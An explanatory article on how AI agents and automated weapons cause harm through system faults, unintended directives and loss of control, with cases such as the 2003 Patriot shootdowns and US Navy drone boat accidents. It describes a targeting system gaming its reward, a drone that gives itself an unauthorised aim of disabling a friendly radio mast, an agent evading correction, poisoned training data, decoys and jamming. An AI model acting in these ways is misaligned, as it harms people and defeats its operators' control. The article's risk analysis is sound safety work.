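# Loss of control, unintended directives and system faults: how AI agents can cause harm in military and safety-critical systems

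## What the three risk categories are and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out through tools, machines or weapons. Armed forces already run agents on their computer networks and are building others to help plan operations and pick targets. Three things can go wrong with an agent that has the power to do harm. A system fault occurs when part of the agent fails or is unsuited to the conditions. An unintended directive is an order that the agent acts on although no authorised person meant to give it. Loss of control occurs when people cannot correct or stop the agent in time to prevent the harm. The three often occur together, but telling them apart matters because a fix for one, such as a better camera for a system fault, may do nothing for another.

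### Agents and older automation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Some air defence batteries came close to this decades ago, long before AI agents. The US Army's Patriot missile system sorted objects in the sky by criteria that its designers had fixed in advance. In 2003 its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, according to Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Such a battery applies fixed rules in the mode a person has set, and does not work out a plan.

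Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy from agency, which people often confuse. They define autonomy as the power to act and decide independently, and agency as the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve a goal in a complex setting with little direct supervision. A system has more agency when its environment and goal are more complex, when it does more of the work unaided, and when it is more able to adapt. By these definitions, a Patriot battery has a good deal of autonomy but very little agency. The reverse is impossible because agency requires some autonomy.

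Planning programs that follow hand-written rules have also existed for decades. The newer component is the large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, which lets an agent take orders in ordinary language and plan for situations that nobody listed beforehand. Rickli and Knappe describe four modules in such a system: one gathers data from sensors, one sets goals and plans, one acts through tools or motors, and one adjusts later behaviour based on feedback. They add that agentic AI has no universally accepted definition, and writers do define it differently.

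For the study of risk, the important difference between a rule-following interceptor and an AI agent is how they handle orders. The interceptor's orders amount to little more than a switch setting, so there is hardly anything to misread. An agent has to turn a sentence into a plan, and the sentence may leave out most of what the speaker had in mind.

The systems armed forces use today fall at many points between these two. US Army Cyber Command uses agents inside the Army's own networks. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people train the agents in an isolated test environment, check their work on the live network and loosen the limits step by step. He said none had strayed so far, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), but this is the command's assessment of its own agents. In June the Pentagon launched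 a programme for battle management, decision support and targeting, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. In Ukraine the 429th Achilles brigade has tested AI navigation on a ground vehicle in combat, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). The US is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, but a new combatant command needs authority from Congress. Despite its name, the command's mission covers unmanned systems in general, many of which are drones that a pilot steers remotely and are therefore not agents.

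### Three questions to ask of an incident

An investigator can sort an incident by asking three things about it.

1. *Did a part fail, or prove unfit for the conditions?* If so, there was a system fault: a defect in hardware, software, data or design. A trained model that cannot handle the conditions it meets counts as defective in this sense even when it runs exactly as its makers built it.
2. *Did the agent act on an order no authorised person meant to give?* If so, there was an unintended directive. A directive is anything the agent treats as an instruction to act. It may be a forged message, a stray line in a document or an officer's real order stretched beyond what the officer meant.
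3. *Once people knew, could they stop or correct it in time?* If they could not, there was loss of control.

The first two questions are about where the wrong action came from. The third is about whether anyone could still correct it, and its answer does not depend on the other two. Fire investigators likewise treat the cause of a fire and the failure of the sprinklers as separate findings. An event can therefore fall into one, two or all three categories. A report that records only that the operators lost control is incomplete, because it leaves out what the agent was doing wrong when they lost it.

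In the third question, "could" means that people had a working channel to the agent, enough time to use it, and good enough information to act on. An operator who had all three and still let the action through made a mistake, possibly a terrible one, but did not lose control. Late discovery alone is not enough to count as lost control, because people discover a great deal of harm only afterwards and the category would then include nearly everything.

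The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how hard it can be to classify a case. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Puscas blames a mix of causes, including the ten-second veto, confusing displays and poor training, and explicitly does not blame a failure of the system itself. Applying the first question leads to a stricter judgement, because operational training had already shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and nobody had corrected this. A weapon that cannot reliably tell friendly aircraft from missiles is unfit for use where friendly aircraft are flying, even if no component broke. The answer to the third question is open to disagreement, because control can be lost gradually. The operators had a veto, but ten seconds with a confusing display may have given them no real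 chance to use it.

### One drone over a bridge

In a hypothetical case, an army posts an armed patrol drone over a river crossing. An officer gives it only one instruction, "keep the bridge clear," meaning that no enemy vehicle should get across.

In the first version, glare from low winter sun fills the camera, and the drone's software labels a farm tractor an armoured carrier. The drone begins a forty-second attack run, but an operator watching the video sees the tractor and calls off the attack after ten seconds. This is only a system fault. A cracked lens may have caused the glare, or the lens may have been intact and the model may never have met such light in training. Both count as system faults, but the second is also called functional insufficiency, which means harmful behaviour with nothing broken. If the attack run took only five seconds, the operator, who needs ten, could not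 stop it in time, and the same system fault would come with loss of control.

In the second version, the camera is clean and the software correctly labels two vehicles as ambulances. The drone still drives them back with warning shots, because it takes the officer's order to keep the bridge clear to mean that no vehicles may be on it. This is an unintended directive, because every part worked correctly but nobody in the chain of command meant to stop ambulances. If the crews radio the officer and a corrected order sends the drone back to its post before a patient is harmed, there has been no loss of control.

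In the third version, a ceasefire takes effect at noon. The officer sends the recall order at 11:50, but the drone stays where it is, and at 12:10 it fires on an enemy truck crossing the bridge. The drone identified the truck correctly and followed the morning's order as the officer had meant it. This is loss of control because people knew the drone had to stop and could not make it stop.

Calling this loss of control doesn't explain why the recall failed, and the cause may add a second category. If the drone's receiver was dead, there was also a system fault. If a forged message told the drone to ignore recalls, there was also an unintended directive. If the enemy jammed the signal, the classification depends on what the radio was designed to withstand. Failing under jamming it was supposed to withstand is a system fault, but if the radio was sound and the interference overwhelmed it, loss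 of control may be the only category that applies.

### Two cases on the border

Engineers may object to calling the tractor incident a fault, because the classifier took in an image and produced a label and a confidence score exactly as it had in testing. Puscas makes a similar point about brittleness, the tendency of an algorithm to fail outside the narrow range of conditions it can handle. A model trained on thousands of pictures of ships may still miss a ship in bad weather, which doesn't necessarily mean that its design is weak.

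A working classifier that misidentifies a target still counts as a system fault, because the order was sound but the system was poorly suited to its surroundings. It helps to ask whether the system acted on a false statement about the world, which is a system fault, or on an instruction nobody meant, which is an unintended directive. "That is an armoured carrier" is a statement that can be false, while "Ambulances must not cross" is an instruction nobody meant. In another of Puscas's examples, a target recognition system earns a reward each time it detects a military truck, and it learns to circle over one small area and detect the same truck repeatedly. This is an unintended directive, because each detection is correct but the system is carrying out a task its designers didn't want.

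The test is harder to apply in practice than in theory. Training can shape both what a system recognises and how it responds, and to an observer on the ground, a drone that fires on ambulances looks the same whether it mistook them for troop carriers or recognised them and fired anyway. Investigators can tell these cases apart only with a record of the sensor inputs, the labels and the orders. Without one, they may have to leave the first two questions open and answer only the third.

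The other difficult case is an agent that adds aims of its own. Every agent does this to some extent, because planning means breaking a large goal into smaller ones. The officer at the bridge would approve of most of these, such as holding altitude, saving the battery and watching the eastern approach. But suppose the drone also sets out, without authorisation, to disable a friendly unit's radio mast because the mast interferes with its video link. The drone has in effect given itself an order. This is an unintended directive, because a directive is whatever the agent treats as an instruction. It becomes loss of control only if people try to correct the drone and fail.

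The narrower usage of "loss of control" separates a stray aim that an operator cancels in a second from one that nobody can cancel, which calls for far more alarm. Many people would use the term for both, as soon as an agent starts to pursue something nobody asked for. The drawback of the narrower usage is that an agent that has begun to evade correction will look like a case of unintended directive until somebody tries to correct it, so the more serious label can be applied late. "Aims of its own" is also a loose phrase for current systems. Rickli and Knappe class today's agents as human-agency AI, meaning that people still set the broad goals. On that view, the attack on the mast is a bad way to pursue the officer's goal, not a goal of the agent's own.

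### What other classifications catch

These three categories are a working division, not an official standard, and official rules divide the risks differently. US policy, for instance, uses the term "unintended engagement", which roughly means a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. Any of the three categories of risk could cause one.

Puscas's taxonomy for UNIDIR comes closest to the three categories. The first of its two clusters covers risks of the technology. Safety risks are unintended failures inherent in how AI systems work, and security risks are deliberate attacks on those systems. Human-machine interaction risks can lead to accidents even when the machine performs as its designers intended. The second cluster covers risks to international security, which are miscalculation, escalation and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

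The safety heading covers both brittleness and badly specified tasks, so it includes most of the cases covered by the first question and some of those covered by the second. Splitting them is useful because the officer at the bridge can do something about a vague order but very little about a model's training. But the UNIDIR scheme accounts for intent, which the three questions leave out. In one of Puscas's scenarios, an attacker tampers with the "enemy" and "non-enemy" categories in a combat drone's data. The drone labels civilian buses as military vehicles, and its remote operators, pressed for time and reassured by a high confidence score, approve the strikes. In another, the attacker paints military insignia on the buses. The drone makes the same error, but the operators notice and switch off the recognition software. Both cases count as system faults under the first question and are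 separated by outcome under the third, but this classification leaves out the attacker. An army that treats sabotage as a technical defect may repair the model without stopping the saboteur from trying again.

The interaction heading in the UNIDIR scheme also covers a case that the three categories miss. Operators who trust a machine too much may be fully able to stop it but never try. Under the third question they have not lost control, and none of the three labels describes their mistake. But the UNIDIR scheme has no heading for the subject of the third question, whether people could still have stopped the harm once they saw it coming.

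The three categories also don't measure consequences. Puscas imagines a reconnaissance drone that drifts across a tense border because its computer vision fails over rough terrain. The cause is an ordinary system fault, but the neighbouring state may mistake the flight for an attack and shoot back. Only the second UNIDIR cluster, which has a heading for escalation, covers that outcome.

A much longer list comes from CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre. For *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 4,641 statements of concern from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of military autonomy. They removed duplicates and anything that was untestable or not a legal or ethical matter, then sorted the remaining 565 "risk elements" into 13 groups, the dimensions of the title. Each element is a question that a commander can work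 through before a mission or a procurement officer can turn into a contract requirement. They declined to rank the elements by how often each one came up, because an element can be important even if few documents mention it. Only two mentioned the ability to recognise an act of surrender, for example, though it plainly matters in many operations.

Several of the dimensions overlap with the three categories. The one on command and control corresponds to loss of control, and it lists error, miscommunication, malfunction and enemy action as ways a commander can lose it. The dimensions on adequate testing and on mission duration and geographic extent both relate to system faults. A long or far-ranging mission can take a system out of the conditions its planners assumed. The dimension on shared terminology deals with one source of unintended directives, which is an operator and a designer using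 the same word for different things. Another dimension covers keeping logs of sensor inputs, operator actions and internal processes, which an investigator would need to tell whether a system misidentified an ambulance or misinterpreted an order.

The remaining dimensions cover the degree of autonomy, the provenance of data and software, the pairing of people with machines, training, the continuity of legal accountability, the necessity of using autonomy at all, the presence of people and objects that the law protects, and civil and natural rights, including bias. The last four cover problems that the three questions can miss, such as deliberate misuse. If the officer at the bridge deliberately orders the drone to fire on ambulances, no part fails, the drone does what the officer intended, and it would return if recalled. The three questions would not reveal a problem, even though the attack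 may well be a war crime. The dimension on protected persons would flag the attack, and the one on accountability covers whether a human is legally responsible for each component in use at every moment of an operation. Stumborg and colleagues also tried to remove wording that treats machines as if they were people, because machines cannot be held accountable under the law of armed conflict. Classifying an action as a "system fault" or "unintended directive" identifies where it came from but does not settle who is to blame.

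The necessity dimension applies before any of the three categories. It concerns whether the autonomous system offers enough military advantage over a non-autonomous one to justify its risks. At the bridge, a sentry with a radio might have been enough.

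## How technical faults turn into harmful actions

A technical fault can exist in a machine for years without hurting anyone. It causes harm only if it produces an error in the machine's internal workings, the error changes what the machine does, and someone is exposed to the result. Engineers describe this as a chain from fault to error to failure to harm. A safeguard can break the chain at any link, but one designed for worn-out parts may not help when a model has never learned to recognise a tractor.

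### From fault to harm

A *fault* is a defect, such as a cracked lens on a drone. An *error* is a wrong value inside the system, which people outside it may not notice. For example, sunlight scatters in the crack, and the software labels a tractor as an "armoured carrier". The error becomes a *failure* when it makes the system behave wrongly in the outside world, as when the drone turns and begins its attack run. *Harm* follows if the drone hits the tractor.

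No step is certain to lead to the next. A crack at the edge of the lens may never catch the sun. A wrong label that lasts for a single video frame disappears if the software averages its labels over thirty frames. The operator who called off the attack on the tractor stopped a failure before it did harm. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) makes a similar distinction, using "failure" for any loss of intended function and "accident" only for a failure that does people unintended harm. Some failures of an armed agent are hard to see because a failed system may keep running, but in a different way. An operator will notice if a drone drops into the river, but may not notice if it flies smoothly towards the wrong target.

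A failure at one level of a system becomes a fault at the next. When a radio's power supply stops working, for example, the power supply has failed and the radio has a fault. Investigators can therefore trace an accident back through many faults, and they may disagree about which one to call the cause.

### Broken parts, wrong designs and unfit models

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, deals with two kinds of failure. Bell, a former chair of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) working group on functional safety, describes random hardware failures as the result of physical faults, such as wear and tear, that occur at random times. Systematic failures result from mistakes in specification or design. Ten thousand identical radio receivers wear out on different days, so engineers can count the breakdowns and calculate a failure rate.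 A design mistake is in every receiver from the start, and each one fails whenever the triggering circumstances arise.

Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same time. Engineers have to change the design to remove the fault, because a new computer would run the same program.

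Under IEC 61508, engineers work out what a safety function must do and then how dependable it has to be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the blade must stop within one second. An inspector can check that with a ruler and a stopwatch. "Do not attack civilian vehicles" is much harder to check, because nobody can list in measurable terms what every civilian vehicle looks like from every angle and in every light.

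Carmakers ran into this problem with cameras and driver assistance, and a separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, now covers it. The standard addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies, which ISO (2022) defines as gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or shortcomings in how its electronic parts perform. Faults that break something stay under ISO 26262, the automotive counterpart of IEC 61508. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides faults in outward-looking sensors between the two standards. A light detector that loses sensitivity is a random hardware failure and a crash in a sensor's built-in software is a systematic one, so both fall under ISO 26262. Dirt on a radar cover exposes a performance limit, so it falls under ISO 21448. Some cases fall partly under both, such as a fractured lens that lets moisture condense inside. A cracked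 lens that causes trouble only in low winter sun would also fall under both.

Trained models add mostly to functional insufficiency because labelled examples take the place of a specification, so a gap in the examples is a gap in the specification. When a programmer writes a rule for recognising vehicles, a reviewer can find the line of code and correct it. A trained model is a very large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the outputs match the labelled examples. The model labels the tractor an armoured carrier because the examples contained too few tractors in low sun, even though the chip computed correctly and no line of code is wrong.

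AI systems can still have ordinary faults, such as a chip that overheats or a programmer's error that feeds the model images with two colour channels swapped, but engineers already had methods for dealing with those. The automotive guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and the tools, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025).

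An analysis that looks only for malfunctions can therefore pass a dangerous component. Under ISO 26262, a part whose malfunction seems harmless is rated QM, which places it outside the safety levels. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a QM part can still cause a hazard without malfunctioning. The people revising IEC 61508 have faced the same difficulty. The draft third edition, as described in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, sorts AI software into three classes by how well existing safety methods can handle it. The draft covers class I software, but it covers class II software only with extra requirements from another document. For class III, its safety levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software but not to the software itself.

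### The arithmetic of a backup

Engineers traditionally guard against an unreliable part by fitting two. If each unit fails with probability *p* = 0.001 and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability *p*², or 1 in a million. But failures are rarely completely independent. Two units may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design mistake, and a single cause can then disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

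A simple way to allow for it is to split each unit's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that hit both units at once, and the remainder, 1 − β, comes from causes that hit one unit alone. The probability that both fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both units, and the second is the probability that both fail independently. With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both units fail about 1 time in 10,000. A shared cause behind only a tenth of the failures therefore makes the units about a hundred times as likely to fail together as simple multiplication suggests.

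| Fraction of failures with a shared cause (β) | Probability that both units fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third unit of the same kind hardly changes the result. At β = 0.1, three separate breakdowns at once are extremely unlikely, but if the shared cause disables all three units, the total probability of failure stays at about 1 in 10,000. Spending money on removing shared causes therefore improves safety far more than spending it on more copies.

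Two copies of one trained model are close to the bottom row of the table. Given the same image, they produce the same label, so β for their misjudgements approaches 1. Separate cameras help a little, because a tractor that looks like a carrier from one angle may not from another. The second copy still protects against a computer crash. Suppose the computer crashes on 1 in 100,000 passes over the bridge and the model mislabels a vehicle on 1 in 1,000. A second computer running the same model nearly eliminates the risk from crashes, which was about 1% of the total, but does not reduce the 99% that comes from mislabelling.

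The formula comes from hardware engineering. Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) gives a method for estimating the effect of hardware-related common causes, and the third edition of the hardware part, which reached the proof stage on 13 November 2026, adds requirements on them. Applying β to misjudgements by models extends that method. Two models from different makers could still share many errors if both were trained on the same pictures, and the only way to find out is to test them on the same difficult cases and count how often both are wrong.

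In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre warns that a flaw shared by every weapon of one type could cause large numbers of them to fail at the same time.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone makes 100 test passes over a mock bridge and never picks a wrong target. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the rate is *r*, the probability of *n* clean passes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the value of *r* that makes this probability 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* for small *r*, that rate is about 3/*n*.

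The failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean passes, or 0.3% after 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean passes, which is about seven months of flying at one pass every ten minutes, day and night. If one pass goes wrong, the required number rises to about 47,000.

The 3/*n* rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The mix of test passes has to match the mix the drone will fly in use. Thirty thousand passes in August provide very little evidence of how it will perform in low January sun. The passes also have to be independent trials, and flying past one parked tractor 30,000 times is closer to a single trial. Engineers can run 30,000 passes much faster in a simulation, but the bound then applies to the simulated world, and somebody has to show that its glare looks like real glare.

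The system must also stay the same throughout testing for the results to remain valid. If engineers retrain the model after 20,000 passed tests, those results no longer apply to the model in use. Even an unchanged model can lose accuracy when the world around it changes. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a war, so that the pictures used for training and testing no longer match the soldiers in the field.

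Careful design can support a stronger claim than the number of tests alone. Engineers may be able to prove that a simple interlock works in every state it can reach, although they cannot do this for a complex system. The IEC's guide says that testing is essential, but that in practice nobody can test all possible behaviour of complex electronics.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of such a chain in a highly automated weapon predates trained models. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises.

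One was how the battery's computer classified targets. It recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types in existence worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards the base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and fitted to the weapons Iraq was known to have. The computer applied its criteria correctly, so in today's terms this was a functional insufficiency.

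The Tornado also had a fault in its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio challenges. The fault was most likely in the power supply. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The cockpit should have shown a warning, but according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the power failure had also disabled the warning light. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

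The battery had its own identification problem because nobody had loaded its equipment with the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. Relying on the relay also left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic.

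In this battery, the lack of an IFF reply was among the features that marked a track as a missile, so the transponder was not an independent check on the computer's classification. The dead transponder removed the evidence that the Tornado was friendly and added to the evidence that it was hostile. The board concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

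According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Puscas reports a ten-second window for a veto, but the two figures may describe different stages of an engagement. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms.

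After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any launch. But the computers stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. The command centre also marked the track as a missile, and seconds later a second battery did the same. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's finding that these matching reports made everyone more confident. According to Central Command's summary, the centre then ordered the battery to launch two missiles. One F/A-18 pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died.

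The summary did not explain how the operators came to mistake a jet for a missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who later studied the shootdowns for the Army, gives a fuller account. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track on the radar. There was no missile, and the computer had not misread the jet. The officer in charge then said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

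On this account, the second shootdown combined a system fault with an unintended directive, since the officer had not meant to order a launch. It also shows that a second report may add little evidence. If the same interference affected both batteries, both reports reflected the same error, and the crews had no basis for their growing confidence.

The inquiries differ in how far back they trace the causes. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's longer list of causes is more convincing, because air defenders had good reason to expect transponders to fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly and that many training exercises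 had already shown this. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had shown the will to fix the problem.

The Defense Science Board also found that air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks rather than the war it was in. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. If the computer had misclassified 1 in 1,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms for 9 real ones.

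Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about 1 in 20,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 trials without a failure would have shown only that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, so a system with Patriot's wartime record could have passed such a test. The comparison is rough because many sorties never came near a battery, while others passed several.

Hawley traces the chain back furthest, to the 1970s. The engineers who built Patriot's automatic mode adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly would be flying. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, in far more crowded airspace. The Army at first instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. Changes since 2003 include extra oversight of launch decisions and training on similar incidents. But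 Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

The problem also occurs outside Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet after its crew mistook friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit.

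### The drone boat collision of July 2025

A more recent but much less documented case involves autonomous vessels. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water, as Reuters reported from videos of the crash. The boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the drifting boat from the footage as probably a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as probably a BlackSea GARC, a high-speed type. Neither report mentions injuries from the collision.

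One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the crash resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The same person gave that explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier, in which a BlackSea boat under tow capsized its support boat. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation rests on a single anonymous source. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, but did not say whether the crash was the reason.

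The collision required both a stalled boat and a second boat that failed to avoid it. A boat that stalls in open water does no harm by itself, and many designers would choose stopping as its safe state, the condition a system enters when something goes wrong. But stopping is safe only if other vessels keep clear. There is no public explanation of why the second boat did not, and the right repair depends on the cause. Its sensors may have missed a low grey hull, they may have detected it while the steering software received no usable warning, or a person may have been responsible for keeping the boats apart.

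If the anonymous source is right about the communication breakdown, the fault may have been in how the components worked together rather than in any one of them. One company can test a hull and another its steering software, and both may pass. Only a test of the complete boat, with other boats around it, would reveal that the two do not exchange the right information. The Navy was running that kind of test off California.

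### Safeguards against faults, and against an enemy

Engineers reduce shared causes of failure by using backups that work on different principles, a practice called diverse redundancy. The bridge drone could carry a radar or a thermal imager beside its camera, since low sun that fills the camera with glare does not affect the radar. If this cut β from 0.1 to 0.01, the pair in the earlier example would fail together about 1 time in 91,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Different sensors can still make the same mistake for different reasons. A radar could confuse a tractor with an armoured carrier because both are large metal objects, and a thermal imager could confuse them because both have hot engines.

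Two sensors will sometimes disagree, and someone has to decide in advance what the drone does then. Allowing it to attack only when both report a carrier will prevent many wrongful attacks, but the drone will also miss more real carriers. If each sensor independently misses 5% of them, the drone will miss nearly 10%. That is acceptable for a patrol drone, but when an air-defence battery is under attack, each missile it misses may kill people.

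A backup does not have to use AI. An ISO/IEC (2024) technical report on AI and functional safety covers the use of non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. On the drone, a simple circuit could cut power to the weapon whenever the aircraft leaves a set area. The circuit does not depend on recognising vehicles, so the model's mistakes cannot affect it. However, it would not protect the tractor while the drone is inside that area.

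Self-checks look for signs of a broken part, such as a low voltage, a corrupted file or a processor that has stopped responding. These checks can fail too. As the Tornado case shows, a warning light that loses power along with the radio it monitors cannot alert the crew. The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended a cockpit warning that works in every failure mode, and an IFF check by radio after every take-off.

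Self-checks do much less against functional insufficiency, because nothing is broken. Every reading is normal while the model labels the tractor a carrier. Designers can add software that compares each new image with the training data and flags unfamiliar ones, which catches some of these cases. The software will miss an image that it rates as familiar but that the model still mislabels.

Testing in the conditions of use is the main defence against functional insufficiency. For the drone, this means testing in winter sun, farm traffic and smoke. For Patriot, it would have meant testing in skies crowded with friendly aircraft, some with transponders that weren't working. Testers also have to depart from their script, because Hawley saw the old mistakes return when tests did so.

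All three safeguards are weaker against an enemy. A failure rate from testing is an average over conditions that arise by chance, but an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that cause failure. Suppose the drone mislabels vehicles only when the sun strikes them at one rare angle, which happens on 1 pass in 10,000. An enemy who discovers this can set up a mirror and produce the error on every pass, so the measured rate no longer applies, even though the test was accurate.

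Using different kinds of sensors makes the drone harder to deceive, because a decoy has to fool the radar as well as the camera, but an enemy with enough time can build one that does. Self-checks may not help, since a decoy leaves every component in working order. An enemy can also exploit the drone's safe state. If the drone returns to base whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy with a jammer can drive it away from the bridge. If it instead stays and keeps its weapon live, jamming can prevent its recall.

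Standards for faults were not written to deal with deliberate deception. The IEC's 2004 guide states that IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people who damage a system's safety. The standard's draft third edition requires engineers to consider hostile acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the precautions to other standards, such as those on cybersecurity. Even if cybersecurity keeps intruders out of the drone's software, someone can still park a convincing wooden carrier beside the river. Once the army has retrained its model to recognise that decoy, the enemy can build a different one, and the army must start its count of clean trials again from zero.

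## How an agent comes to act on an order nobody meant to give

An agent with accurate sensors and a well-trained model can still do harm if it acts on the wrong order. Leaving aside agents that add steps of their own, this can happen in four ways: someone sends a command by accident, an old order stays in force after circumstances change, an enemy forges or plants an order, or the agent misreads a genuine order. A second camera or a self-check will not catch these problems, because every part of the machine may be working correctly.

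### Commands sent by accident

A stray command is a valid instruction sent by accident. An operator may press the wrong key, or a program meant for a simulator may run on the live network. The machine receives the command over its usual channel and carries it out because nothing in the message shows that it was a mistake.

An accident of this kind happened in California on 23 June 2025, while the US Navy was testing unmanned vessels. A support boat was towing one of them out of Channel Islands Harbor when the unmanned vessel's engine came on at about 3:28 p.m. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and overturned it, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and urgently asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol for help, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the first report of the accident.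 Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The organization held a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had produced the command. The Maritime Executive reported, without citing a source, that a human participant sent it. The anonymous source who spoke to Reuters gave the same explanation as for the July collision, a mix of software failures and human error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) combines these explanations but adds no evidence.

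"Unintended directive" is the safest label because it fits every account. The engine started on an instruction that no authorised person meant to give, whether an operator's finger slipped or a program issued the command.

The accident probably involved a system fault as well. If the Reuters source is right, software helped to produce the command or failed to stop it. Even if a person alone was to blame, the boat's engine could apparently start on one mistaken command while the boat was attached to another by a towline. That design is poorly suited to towing because it depends on the crew remembering to disable the engine every time. An engineer could argue that an engine should start on command, and that the accident was a failure of procedure because the crew should have disabled it before the tow.

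There was also loss of control if nobody could have stopped the engine in time, but no public account makes clear whether anyone could. Anyone trying to stop it may have had only a few seconds. A boat on a 20-metre towline, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared relative to the boat pulling it, draws level in about four and a half seconds.

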